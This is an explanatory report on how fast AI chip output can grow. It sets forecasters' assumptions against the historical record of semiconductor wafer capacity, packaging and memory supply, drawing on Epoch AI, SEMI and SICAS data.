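# Chip Output Growth in AI Compute Forecasts Compared with the Historical Record

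## What exactly grows when "chip production" grows?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known examples. The size of a training run is a count of single arithmetic operations, or FLOP: the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the time they run, times the fraction of that speed the software manages to use. Anyone forecasting AI a few years ahead therefore needs some view of how many chips there will be. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists chip volume, with the cost of computation and the supply of electricity, among the things that determine whether AI can reach the hundred-billion-dollar training runs projected for 2030. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI and the hardware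 behind it.)

Forecasters usually express growth in chip supply as a yearly factor, this year's amount divided by last year's, so 1.2x a year means growth of 20%. Because growth compounds, output after five years is 2.5 times larger at 1.2x a year and 32 times larger at 2x a year. Some forecasts assume rates far above the chip industry's usual growth, which raises the question of whether anything has ever grown that fast.

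"Chip production" can mean the amount of silicon that factories process, the number of finished AI chips, the computing power of those chips, or the money customers pay for them. These measures can grow at very different rates in the same year, and most apparent conflicts between forecasts and the historical record come from comparing growth in one measure with growth in another.

### From wafer to finished chip

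Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon, in factories called fabs. Wafer capacity is the number of wafers that fabs can process in a month or a year. It means little without the wafer size, since a 12-inch wafer, the size advanced fabs use, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. Industry statistics often account for this by using total wafer area instead, in millions of square inches.

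Most companies that design AI chips have other companies make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's supply. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC builds the circuits on each wafer, and for the finest features it needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

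The leading accelerators are made on TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm process families, according to the methodology of Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset. (The names mark manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means a newer one.) "Leading-edge capacity" is wafer capacity on the most advanced processes, but analysts define those differently. Epoch AI counts 5 nm and below, while some industry estimates include 7 nm.

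After processing, the wafer is cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. One wafer yields dozens of usable dies, depending on their size and how many have flaws. Each finished chip also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic and feed it data. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. TSMC joins the dies and memory into one package with a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A mistake at this late step is costly because it can ruin both the logic and the memory.

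Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Sales in one quarter therefore largely reflect factory work from the quarter before. Sales can also differ from production for a while because companies hold chips back. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers.

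Finished chips vary so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure computing power. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but supplied more than 66% of the computing capacity. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

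### The slowest stage sets the pace

Epoch AI writes that production "scales only as fast as the slowest link". An accelerator needs its dies, its memory and a place on the packaging line, and extra dies can't make up for missing memory. Suppose each stage can supply enough for 100 chips this year. Next year the fabs make dies for 200 chips, the packaging lines can handle 190, and the memory makers deliver enough HBM for 140. Output is then 140 chips, a growth factor of 1.4x, and 60 sets of dies go into storage.

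The stages of chip production do grow at different rates. Between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates imply growth of about 30% in the world's output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, and of about 49% in the value of HBM. CoWoS capacity rose by nearly 90% over the same year, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. The HBM figure is in dollars, while the other two are in wafers. Epoch AI infers wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer, so a price rise would look like extra wafers. Its estimates of 3 nm wafer output in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Growth in wafer output is also 53%, rather than 30%, if all of 2025 is compared with all of 2024 instead of comparing the two fourth quarters.

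Logic wafers have the lowest of those growth rates, but Epoch AI considers HBM to have been perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. The bottleneck is the stage with the least capacity to spare for AI, which need not be the slowest-growing stage. AI chips use only part of the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, so TSMC can reallocate wafers from smartphone chips and other products, giving AI customers more than new capacity alone would allow. Memory makers have done something similar, which has raised memory prices for buyers of phones, cars and games consoles.

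### The output identity

Four factors, multiplied together, give the computing power that fabs turn out in a year:

**computing power produced = wafers made × share given to AI × usable chip area per wafer × performance per unit of area**

The equation counts logic wafers. HBM and packaging enter it as limits, since dies that never get their memory add nothing to the total. Because the factors multiply, so do their growth factors, and modest changes in several of them add up to a large change in the product. The numbers in this example are invented, and round:

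| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers made | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.10x |
| Share given to AI | 10% | 20% | 2.00x |
| Usable chip area per wafer | 50,000 mm² | 52,500 mm² | 1.05x |
| Performance per mm² (arbitrary units) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.30x |
| Computing power produced | 5 billion | 15 billion | 3.0x |

AI computing power triples in a year while wafer capacity grows 10%. Assuming that fab capacity also tripled would greatly overstate its growth, but 10% fab growth doesn't make the tripling of computing power impossible.

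Growth in year 3 depends on which factors can increase again. The share given to AI can't pass 100%, so from 20% it can grow at most fivefold. Usable area is also limited, because a 12-inch wafer has a total area of about 70,700 mm², whatever the yield. If both stay at their year 2 levels while wafers and performance keep growing at the same pace, computing power grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.3, or 1.43. Growth therefore falls from 200% to 43%, even though the fabs are expanding as fast as before. A forecast that has output tripling every year for many years must eventually get most of its growth from new fabs or better chips.

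Better chips have contributed a good deal. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015. This measure differs slightly from the last factor in the equation, performance per square millimetre, because putting two dies in a package instead of one raises only performance per chip. Some of the gain came from less precise arithmetic. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains of this kind were gone by 2025.

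### Stock and output

The stock is all the chips in existence, and output is the number factories make in a year. If the stock is 10 chips and output is 10 a year, the stock doubles to 20 after one year even though output has not grown. If output stays at 10, the stock then grows to 30 and 40, so its yearly growth factor falls from 2x to 1.5x to 1.33x. To keep doubling the stock, the factories would have to make 20 chips in the second year and 40 in the third.

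Production can also grow faster than the stock. With an old stock of 100 chips, a jump in output from 10 to 20 doubles production but raises the stock only from 110 to 130, or 18%. If nobody retires any chips, the stock's growth rate in a given year is that year's output divided by the stock at the start of the year. When output grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock's growth settles at that rate. Over the few years that most AI forecasts cover, the two rates can differ substantially.

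Published figures for AI chips include both cumulative totals and output per period. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in total by late 2025. The consultancy Deloitte also gives a figure of about 20 million, but for output in 2026 alone. If the two counts cover the same kinds of chip, which they may not, the number of AI chips ever shipped roughly doubles in 2026, even if factories make no more than they did in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity added each quarter, which is a measure of output, has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

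Cumulative shipments also differ slightly from the number of chips in use, because each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts and those without power sit in warehouses.

### Revenue and volume

Sales revenue is the easiest thing to measure about the chip industry, but it is a poor proxy for production. Chip sales rose 26.2% in 2025, to $795.6 billion, according to *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit body of chip companies that compiles their sales. Shipments of silicon wafers rose only 5.8% that year, to 12,973 million square inches, according to the industry association SEMI (2026), so the industry took in about 19% more per square inch of silicon than in 2024. Earlier estimates of 22% for sales growth and 5.4% for growth in wafer shipments still circulate.

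Part of that gap reflects a real change in what the fabs were making. AI chips earn far more per square inch than most other chips, so revenue climbs when fabs make more of them, even on the same amount of silicon. Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in about half of all chip revenue in 2026 from some 20 million units, in an industry that sells about a trillion chips a year. (Deloitte gives this as 0.2% of units, but its own numbers work out at 0.002%.)

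In 2026 revenue grew far faster than wafer shipments, and this time price was the main reason. In the first half of the year, chip revenue was 102% higher than a year before and memory revenue was 305% higher, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). Wafer shipments grew about 10%, based on the sum of 3,275 million square inches in the first quarter (SEMI, 2026) and 3,573 million in the second, from Evertiq's *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 7.4% in Q2 2026* (2026). In April the market research firm Gartner (2026) had forecast that prices would rise 125% for DRAM, the working memory of computers, and 234% for NAND, which stores files, and that memory revenue would roughly triple over the year. Price rises of that size would account for nearly all of the tripling, so the forecast implies little growth in volume.

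By December, WSTS was forecasting chip sales of $1.8 trillion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). That would be about 2.3 times the 2025 figure. But silicon wafer shipments rose 13.4% in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), which does not support treating the sales growth as a precedent for more than doubling chip production in a year.

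Revenue can also understate growth in computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets roughly 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

Total wafer area is also a poor measure of growth at the fabs that matter most for AI. The area shipped in 2025 equals about 118 million 12-inch wafers, while Epoch AI's estimates for 3 nm and 5 nm add up to about 3.8 million, or 3% of the total. If those fabs doubled their output, they would add only about three percentage points to the growth of the total.

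### What makes a precedent fair

A past episode of growth is a fair precedent for a forecast if it passes three tests:

- **The same quantity.** Growth in wafers is a precedent for growth in wafers, and growth in revenue is not.
- **A comparable size at the start.** Very high growth rates tend to occur while an industry is still small, which is known as the small-base effect.
- **A comparable duration.** One year of doubling does not show that an industry can double five years running.

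CoWoS packaging shows how the tests work. According to industry reports collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. The midpoints imply growth of about 2.6x. Growth was about 1.9x the next year, and the reports for the end of 2026 imply about 1.4x. This record is a poor precedent, on all three counts, for a forecast that the world's leading-edge wafer capacity will double every year until 2030. Packaging is a different process from making logic wafers. CoWoS started from about 15,000 wafers a month, while fabs were already making some 360,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 5 nm in late 2025. And CoWoS growth had fallen below 2x by the second year. The same record would be a good precedent for a forecast about another new packaging line that starts small and grows for two or three years.

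## How fast has the world's chipmaking capacity grown?

The world's wafer capacity has never grown nearly as fast as CoWoS packaging did in its early years. Since 2010 it has grown by roughly 2% to 9% a year, and the highest annual growth in the published figures is about 16%. Parts of the industry have grown much faster, mainly those moving to a new process or a new wafer size, but some of that growth came from converting older lines.

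Wafer starts are the number of wafers that fabs begin to process, and utilisation is wafer starts divided by capacity. Wafer starts can jump when fabs use idle capacity, so they are a poor guide to how fast companies can build fabs.

### The usual pace and the best years

Chipmakers have met rising demand mostly by processing more wafers. From 2000 to 2019, the number of integrated circuits (ICs) sold grew 6.5% a year, and more wafer starts accounted for 86% of that growth, according to *Record Amount of IC Capacity Forecast to be Added in 2021* (2019) by the former market research firm IC Insights. ICs include all processors and memory chips, but not single transistors or LEDs. Wafer starts therefore grew about 5.6% a year. Capacity grew at a similar pace in the 2010s, by 5.1% a year from 2014 to 2019 and, according to IC Insights' *New IC Manufacturing Lines to Boost Total Industry Wafer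 Capacity 8%* (2018), by 4.8% a year from 2012 to 2017.

Chipmaking capacity rose 8.5% during the chip shortage of 2021, from the equivalent of 223.5 million 8-inch wafers a year to 242.5 million, according to IC Insights figures published by Evertiq. Wafer starts rose 19% that year because utilisation also increased, from 85.5% to 93.8%, so 19% is more than double the rate at which fab capacity grew.

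The fastest growth came in the mid-2000s, when an industry body called SICAS (Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics) collected capacity figures every quarter and the trade publication Semiconductor Digest printed them. IC capacity rose 15.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2007, from 7.8 million to 9.1 million 8-inch wafer equivalents a month, according to the revised table in Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008). (SICAS published weekly figures, converted here to monthly ones by multiplying by 52/12.) The first published estimate, in Semiconductor Digest (2007), was 16.3%. In the revised table, capacity for MOS chips, which use the transistor type behind nearly all modern logic and memory, rose 17.2% over the same year. Over the three years from the end of 2004, IC capacity grew 13.0% a year and MOS capacity 14.5%.

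Capacity grew another 10.4% in 2008, according to Knometa Research's *Industry's aggressive fab expansion plans do not necessarily mean a capacity glut* (2022). Adding that year to the SICAS table gives growth of about 12% a year for the five years to the end of 2008. This average is approximate because the two sources may not count the same fabs. During the financial crisis, chipmakers cut capital spending by 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009 and shut many older lines. Capacity fell 6% in 2009, the largest fall on record according to Semiconductor Digest (2022). Including 2009 lowers the average to less than 9% a year over six years.

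Memory makers also slow their expansion when prices fall, which is one reason capacity forecasts have tended to be too high. In 2018 IC Insights expected capacity to grow 8% in both 2018 and 2019, but it grew 5.8% and then 4.1%. In its 2019 bulletin, IC Insights said the industry could add capacity for up to 17.9 million wafers a year in 2020, but the industry added 13.7 million.

### The booms of the 1990s

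Public capacity figures for the booms of the mid-1990s and 2000 are scarce, and the SICAS table begins only in 2004, so shipments of silicon wafers are the best substitute. They fell from 5.6 billion square inches in 2000 to 3.9 billion in 2001, the lowest total since 1998, according to Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002). If shipments in 1998 were no higher than in 2001, they grew by at least 20% a year from 1998 to 2000.

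Fab capacity probably grew more slowly than that, because the industry had spare capacity when the boom began. A Dataquest analyst described continuing overcapacity among foundries, which make chips for other companies, in Semiconductor Digest's *Foundries could account for 35-45 percent of chip market long term* (1997). Utilisation was 96.4% in the third quarter of 2000 and 64.2% a year later, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Fab utilization reaches four-year high in 2Q* (2004).

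Silicon wafer shipments grew more slowly when measured over a longer period. Quarterly shipments peaked at 1.45 billion square inches in the fourth quarter of 2000, according to *SEMI Reports Decline in Silicon Wafer Shipments* (2001). By the third quarter of 2001 they had fallen to 824 million, the lowest quarterly figure since the end of 1996, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI reports 3Q silicon wafer shipments* (2001). Shipments at the end of 1996 were therefore no higher than 824 million, which implies growth of at least 15% a year over the four years to the peak. From 2000 to 2021, when annual shipments reached 14,165 million square inches according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022), growth averaged only 4.5% a year, though starting at the peak of a boom makes that average look low.

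US government statistics show much faster growth for the same years. American capacity for making semiconductors and related components rose 57.6% in 1996 and 69.8% in 2000, and grew eightfold over the five years from 1996 to 2000, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Capacity* (2001). But that index measures real output, adjusted for product improvements, so a fab that switches to more powerful chips counts as having more capacity even if it processes no more wafers. World silicon shipments less than doubled between the end of 1996 and the end of 2000, if the 1996 level was close to the 2001 low. The index is therefore not a fair precedent for a forecast of wafers, though it might be one for a forecast of computing power.

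Memory makers of the 1990s could raise output greatly without building much. According to Dataquest's *Memories Worldwide* (1995), they bought equipment meant for 16-megabit chips and at first used it to make 4-megabit ones. Converting such a line later would double or triple the bits it could produce, with very little new equipment. Dataquest expected bit capacity to grow mainly through conversion for about two years, while growth in silicon consumption slowed. Japanese memory makers in the 1980s and Korean ones in the 1990s may have set higher records for growth in wafer capacity, but the peak rate has not been established for either.

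### What SEMI expects now

Reliable public data for the whole industry ended when SICAS disbanded in 2011, as Jewell noted in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014). SEMI now tracks 1,612 fabs and production lines individually, but it sells the data, for $5,600 a copy to non-members. Outsiders mostly see the growth rates in SEMI's press releases and product summaries, and can't check them against the data for each fab.

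SEMI (2024) expected total capacity to grow 6% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, to 33.7 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That is much larger than the IC Insights figures, partly because SEMI also counts products other than ICs, so the two series can't be joined. SEMI's latest *World Fab Forecast* (2026) forecasts growth of 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. The AI boom has not pushed the growth of total capacity above its usual range.

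SEMI (2025) forecast that capacity at 300mm (12-inch) fabs would grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) revised the forecast slightly upward, projecting growth of 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029.

These expectations have changed little since before the AI boom. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, SEMI (2022) forecast 9.2 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2025, and the forecast made in 2025 implies about 9.1 million. SEMI (2023) expected 9.6 million in 2026, and the later forecast implies 9.7 million.

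Spending is rising much faster than capacity. SEMI expects spending on equipment for 12-inch fabs to rise 31% in 2026, to $149 billion, and to reach $227 billion in 2029. The number of new 12-inch fabs or lines starting up will rise from 13 in 2026 to 23 in 2027, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). Spending can rise 31% while capacity grows 7% because the spending pays for additions to capacity. If capacity is growing 6% a year and annual additions increase by 31%, growth rises to about 8%. Some of the money goes into upgrading existing lines.

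China's chipmaking capacity has grown faster than the world's. SEMI estimated that it grew 12% in 2023 and forecast growth of 15% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. Over the three years, capacity would rise from about 6.8 million to 10.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or nearly 14% a year. Most other large chipmaking regions were growing 3% to 7% a year. US export controls have steered Chinese state investment towards older processes, so little of this growth adds to the supply of leading-edge wafers.

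### The leading edge and converted lines

Capacity on advanced processes is growing about twice as fast as the total. SEMI's 2025 forecast was that capacity at 7 nm and below would rise 69%, from 850,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2024 to about 1.4 million in 2028, an average of 14% a year. The forecast growth is 15% in 2025, 18% in 2026, and about 10% a year after that. For 5 nm and below, SEMI's 2024 forecast was 13% growth in 2024 and 17% in 2025. The public summaries of SEMI's 2026 forecasts contain no new figures for either category.

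Those rates are well below Epoch AI's estimate that output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose about 30% during 2025. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch AI estimates TSMC's output, while SEMI forecasts global capacity, including Samsung's and Intel's. TSMC may have filled lines that were partly idle, and price rises may have inflated Epoch AI's estimate. Outside estimates of leading-edge production are also very uncertain. In its earlier study of the limits to AI scaling, Epoch AI could only narrow it to between 100,000 and 330,000 wafers a month.

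Capacity grows fastest at the newest process because it starts from zero. SEMI expects capacity at 2 nm and below to rise from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028, which is at least 36% a year. The rest of the capacity at 7 nm and below would grow by at most about a fifth over those three years. A forecaster who applied the 2 nm rate to all leading-edge capacity would therefore overstate its growth.

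Some of a new process's capacity also comes from old lines. In the year to the third quarter of 2007, capacity below 120 nm, then the leading edge, rose 48.9% to about 4 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. By SICAS's first estimates, the increase was 1.33 million wafers a month, while total IC capacity rose by only 1.27 million. Capacity on older processes must therefore have shrunk, through conversion or closure.

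Converting a fab to a newer process can reduce its wafer capacity. Newer processes have more steps, so the same floor space produces 10% to 20% fewer wafers, according to a SEMI analysis in Design & Reuse's *DRAM Capacity Rises from Slump; Sector Faces New Challenges*. SEMI expected DRAM makers to lose about 25,000 wafers a month to such transitions between 2014 and 2016. The fab may still produce more computing power or bits of memory, because each wafer carries more transistors.

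The switch to 12-inch wafers produced the most extreme growth rates in the SICAS data. In the second quarter of 2004, 12-inch capacity rose 92.5%, from 26,600 wafers a week to 51,200, while total IC capacity rose 2.4%. By the end of 2007, 12-inch capacity had reached about 350,000 wafers a week, having grown 73% a year for three and a half years, or more if the 2004 figures were in 8-inch equivalents. Total IC capacity grew about 12% a year over the same period. The 12-inch fabs began as less than a tenth of the industry, so their growth raised total capacity by a much smaller percentage.

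### TSMC and the foundries

TSMC's capacity doubled from 8.18 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2014 to about 16.5 million in 2023, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 8% growth a year. Its capital spending grew 15% a year over the same period. TSMC was already the largest foundry in 2014, so these figures leave out its early decades, when it probably grew faster from a much smaller base.

Figures for foundries as a group give some idea of that earlier growth. In the SICAS data, foundry capacity rose from 171,600 wafers a week in early 2004 to 312,500 at the end of 2007, or about 17% a year. In 1997 Dataquest expected the area of silicon that foundries processed to grow 14% that year and more than 20% a year from 1998 to 2000. But this was a forecast of output made when foundries had excess capacity, so it is weak evidence of how fast they were adding capacity.

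### The highest rates on record

The table gives starting sizes in 8-inch equivalents a month, except for silicon shipments. One 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25.

| Quantity | Period | Starting size | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World IC capacity | Q3 2006 to Q3 2007 | 7.8 million | 15.7% | Semiconductor Digest |
| World MOS capacity | Q3 2006 to Q3 2007 | 7.5 million | 17.2% | Semiconductor Digest |
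| World IC capacity | End of 2004 to end of 2007 | 6.4 million | 13.0% | Semiconductor Digest |
| World IC capacity | End of 2003 to end of 2008 | 5.8 million | about 12% | Semiconductor Digest, Knometa Research |
| World IC capacity | 2016 to 2021 | 14.9 million | 6.3% | Evertiq |
| World capacity, all products | 2023 to 2025 | 29.7 million | 6%, then 7% (forecast) | SEMI |
| World 12-inch capacity | End of 2024 to 2028 | 19 million | 7% (forecast) | SEMI |
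| World capacity, 7 nm and below | 2024 to 2028 | 1.9 million | 14% (forecast) | SEMI |
| World capacity, below 120 nm | Q3 2006 to Q3 2007 | 2.7 million | 48.9% | Semiconductor Digest |
| World 12-inch capacity | Q2 2004 to Q4 2007 | 0.5 million or less | at least 73% | Semiconductor Digest, Semiconductor Digest |
| Foundry capacity | Q1 2004 to Q4 2007 | 0.7 million | 17% | Semiconductor Digest, Semiconductor Digest |
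| TSMC capacity | 2014 to 2023 | 1.5 million | 8% | Epoch AI |
| World silicon shipments | Q4 1996 to Q4 2000 | 824 million sq in a quarter, or less | at least 15% | Semiconductor Digest, *SEMI Reports Decline in Silicon Wafer Shipments* |

In these data, total world wafer capacity grew by at most about 16% in one year, 13% a year over three years and 12% a year over five. For MOS chips alone, the highest rates were 17% in one year and 14.5% a year over three. Even at 17% a year, capacity would take more than four years to double.

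## How fast has AI chip output grown since 2022, and how did it outrun the fabs?

Epoch AI estimates that AI computing power has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The world's total wafer capacity has recently grown 5% to 7% a year. AI computing power could grow faster than wafer capacity because AI chips used only about a tenth of the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers made in 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding other customers. Each wafer also yielded more computing power than before. CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory go almost entirely into AI chips, so their production had to expand quickly, which was possible because it started small.

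### Computing power sold since 2022

Epoch AI's headline for the 3.3x figure refers to total computing capacity, but Epoch fitted the trend to the computing power that designers sold each quarter, so the figure is a growth rate for output. Quarterly sales grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in large numbers, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an Epoch AI update from October 2026. One year at 6x and two at 2.5x average about 3.3x a year, which matches the overall trend. A forecaster who extends 3.3x into the future is therefore assuming that part of the 2023 boom will repeat.

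The long-run rate may also be slightly too high because the dataset's coverage has widened. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begins its estimates in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. In the January 2026 version, those last three companies account for a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Unless the fit corrects for this, some of the apparent growth comes from counting more companies.

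By the end of 2025, designers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added during the year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. Together these figures imply sales of about 13 million H100e in 2025 and 5 million in 2024. The stock grew faster than output because it was still catching up with the jump in sales of 2023. Some of the chips were also not running yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million. (The number of chips sold by then was also about 20 million, but only because weak older chips happened to balance the strong new ones.)

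Growth in 2026 looks similar. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because Google was moving to more powerful TPUs. That is about half the computing power that all the tracked designers together sold in the last quarter of 2025. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).

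One supplier's best quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, though, and Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024. These signs were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

### How the estimates work

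Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it uses the company's comments to investors to split each quarter's revenue between chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion a year later and $102.3 billion the year after that, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. For the third quarter of 2024, the method gives 791,000 H100 and H200 chips, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. Most ranges in the dataset are wider, with the high end about twice the low end.

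Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Actual performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x, so H100e understate the growth for that kind of work.

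The totals leave out chips from some smaller designers, such as Cerebras and Groq, and the chips Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. They also include retired chips, but growth has been so fast that old chips make up little of the stock.

Amazon's figures are the least certain. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026 because of new disclosures from Amazon. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the cut removes less than 0.8 million H100e, or under 4% of the world total of 20 million.

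### More chips, larger chips and faster silicon

In 2023 most of the growth came from selling more chips. By 2025 most of it came from more powerful ones, as the quarterly figures from Epoch AI show:

| | Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 (Nvidia and Google only) | Q1–Q3 2024 to Q1–Q3 2025 (all tracked designers) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 3.7x | 1.3x |
| Computing power per chip | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| Computing power sold | 5.9x | 2.8x |

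The first column clearly shows the small-base effect. Nvidia and Google sold only about 320,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, compared with 1.19 million a year later. The 2025 column uses data from before the Trainium2 revision. That revision lowers the chip counts for both years and would change the split somewhat.

Two changes raised the average computing power of a chip in 2025. Nvidia replaced the H100 and H200 with its Blackwell generation, which puts more than one logic die in each package. One Blackwell model, the B300, came to supply most of the computing power Nvidia sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Part of the rise also came from Google dropping a weak chip. It stopped making the TPU v5e, which has a fifth of the computing power of an H100, and moved to the v6e, which has nearly as much as an H100.

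Wafer use makes it possible to split the 2.2x into larger chips and faster silicon. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components, the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 7.1% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. That works out at roughly 180,000 wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025, an increase of 2.2x. If 2.2 times as many wafers went into 1.3 times as many chips, each chip took about 1.7 times as much silicon. Computing power per unit of silicon then grew about 1.3x:

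**1.3x more chips × 1.7x more silicon per chip × 1.3x more computing power per unit of silicon ≈ 2.8x**

This split is rough because the wafer figures include silicon for chips that Nvidia made but did not sell, including about 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model for the Chinese market that US export restrictions blocked in April 2025. Counting the silicon in unsold chips but not the chips themselves overstates the growth in chip size and understates the improvement in the silicon itself.

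The output identity splits the same growth into different factors. World output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose about 1.5x from 2024 to 2025, AI's share of it rose 1.4x, and computing power per wafer rose 1.3x. If AI's share had stayed the same, computing power would have doubled instead of nearly tripling. The 1.5x rise in wafer output is far above the forecast growth in advanced capacity, and it may include price rises and idle lines coming back into use.

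Epoch AI's estimates of the share differ. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's separate analysis of 2025 gives about 12%, partly because it assumes a longer delay between making a die and selling the chip, and so compares chip sales with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers. If the share was 11% in both years, reallocation added nothing in 2025, and computing power per wafer must have grown about 1.8x. A rising share seems more likely, since the Explorer's data also show the four designers' spending on logic dies increasing from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion.

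### Packaging and memory started small

According to Epoch AI, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of its HBM, measured by value, in 2025. The more detailed component dataset puts the shares at about 87% for CoWoS and about 90% for HBM. AI companies therefore had few other customers to outbid, so growth depended mainly on suppliers building more capacity.

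To estimate these shares, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the silicon, memory and packaging area each needs, allows for faulty parts, and divides by total supply. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's figure of 192,000. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the annual figures as more reliable than the quarterly ones, but even the annual figures leave about a 5% chance that the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the estimated world supply.

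| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity at year-end, wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 (2.6x) | 65,000–75,000 (1.9x) | 90,000–110,000 (1.4x, forecast) |
| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion (1.9x) | |
| World output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million (1.5x) | |

HBM growth slowed during this period, as did CoWoS growth. From 2024 to 2025, first-quarter HBM sales rose 2.6x, from $2.5 billion to $6.5 billion, while fourth-quarter sales rose 1.5x, from $7.5 billion to $11.2 billion. Sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 were unusually high because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million memory stacks to China that December, worth about $1.4 billion. Because newer generations of HBM have different prices, the amount of memory sold may have grown faster or slower than these dollar figures.

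The export controls freed up HBM for US designers. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, as Chinese demand collapsed and their own demand grew. Their spending on it grew 2.6x, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, while the whole market grew only 1.9x. Nvidia's consumption nearly tripled. By the fourth quarter of 2025 the four were taking 97% of supply, so any further growth has to come from making more HBM.

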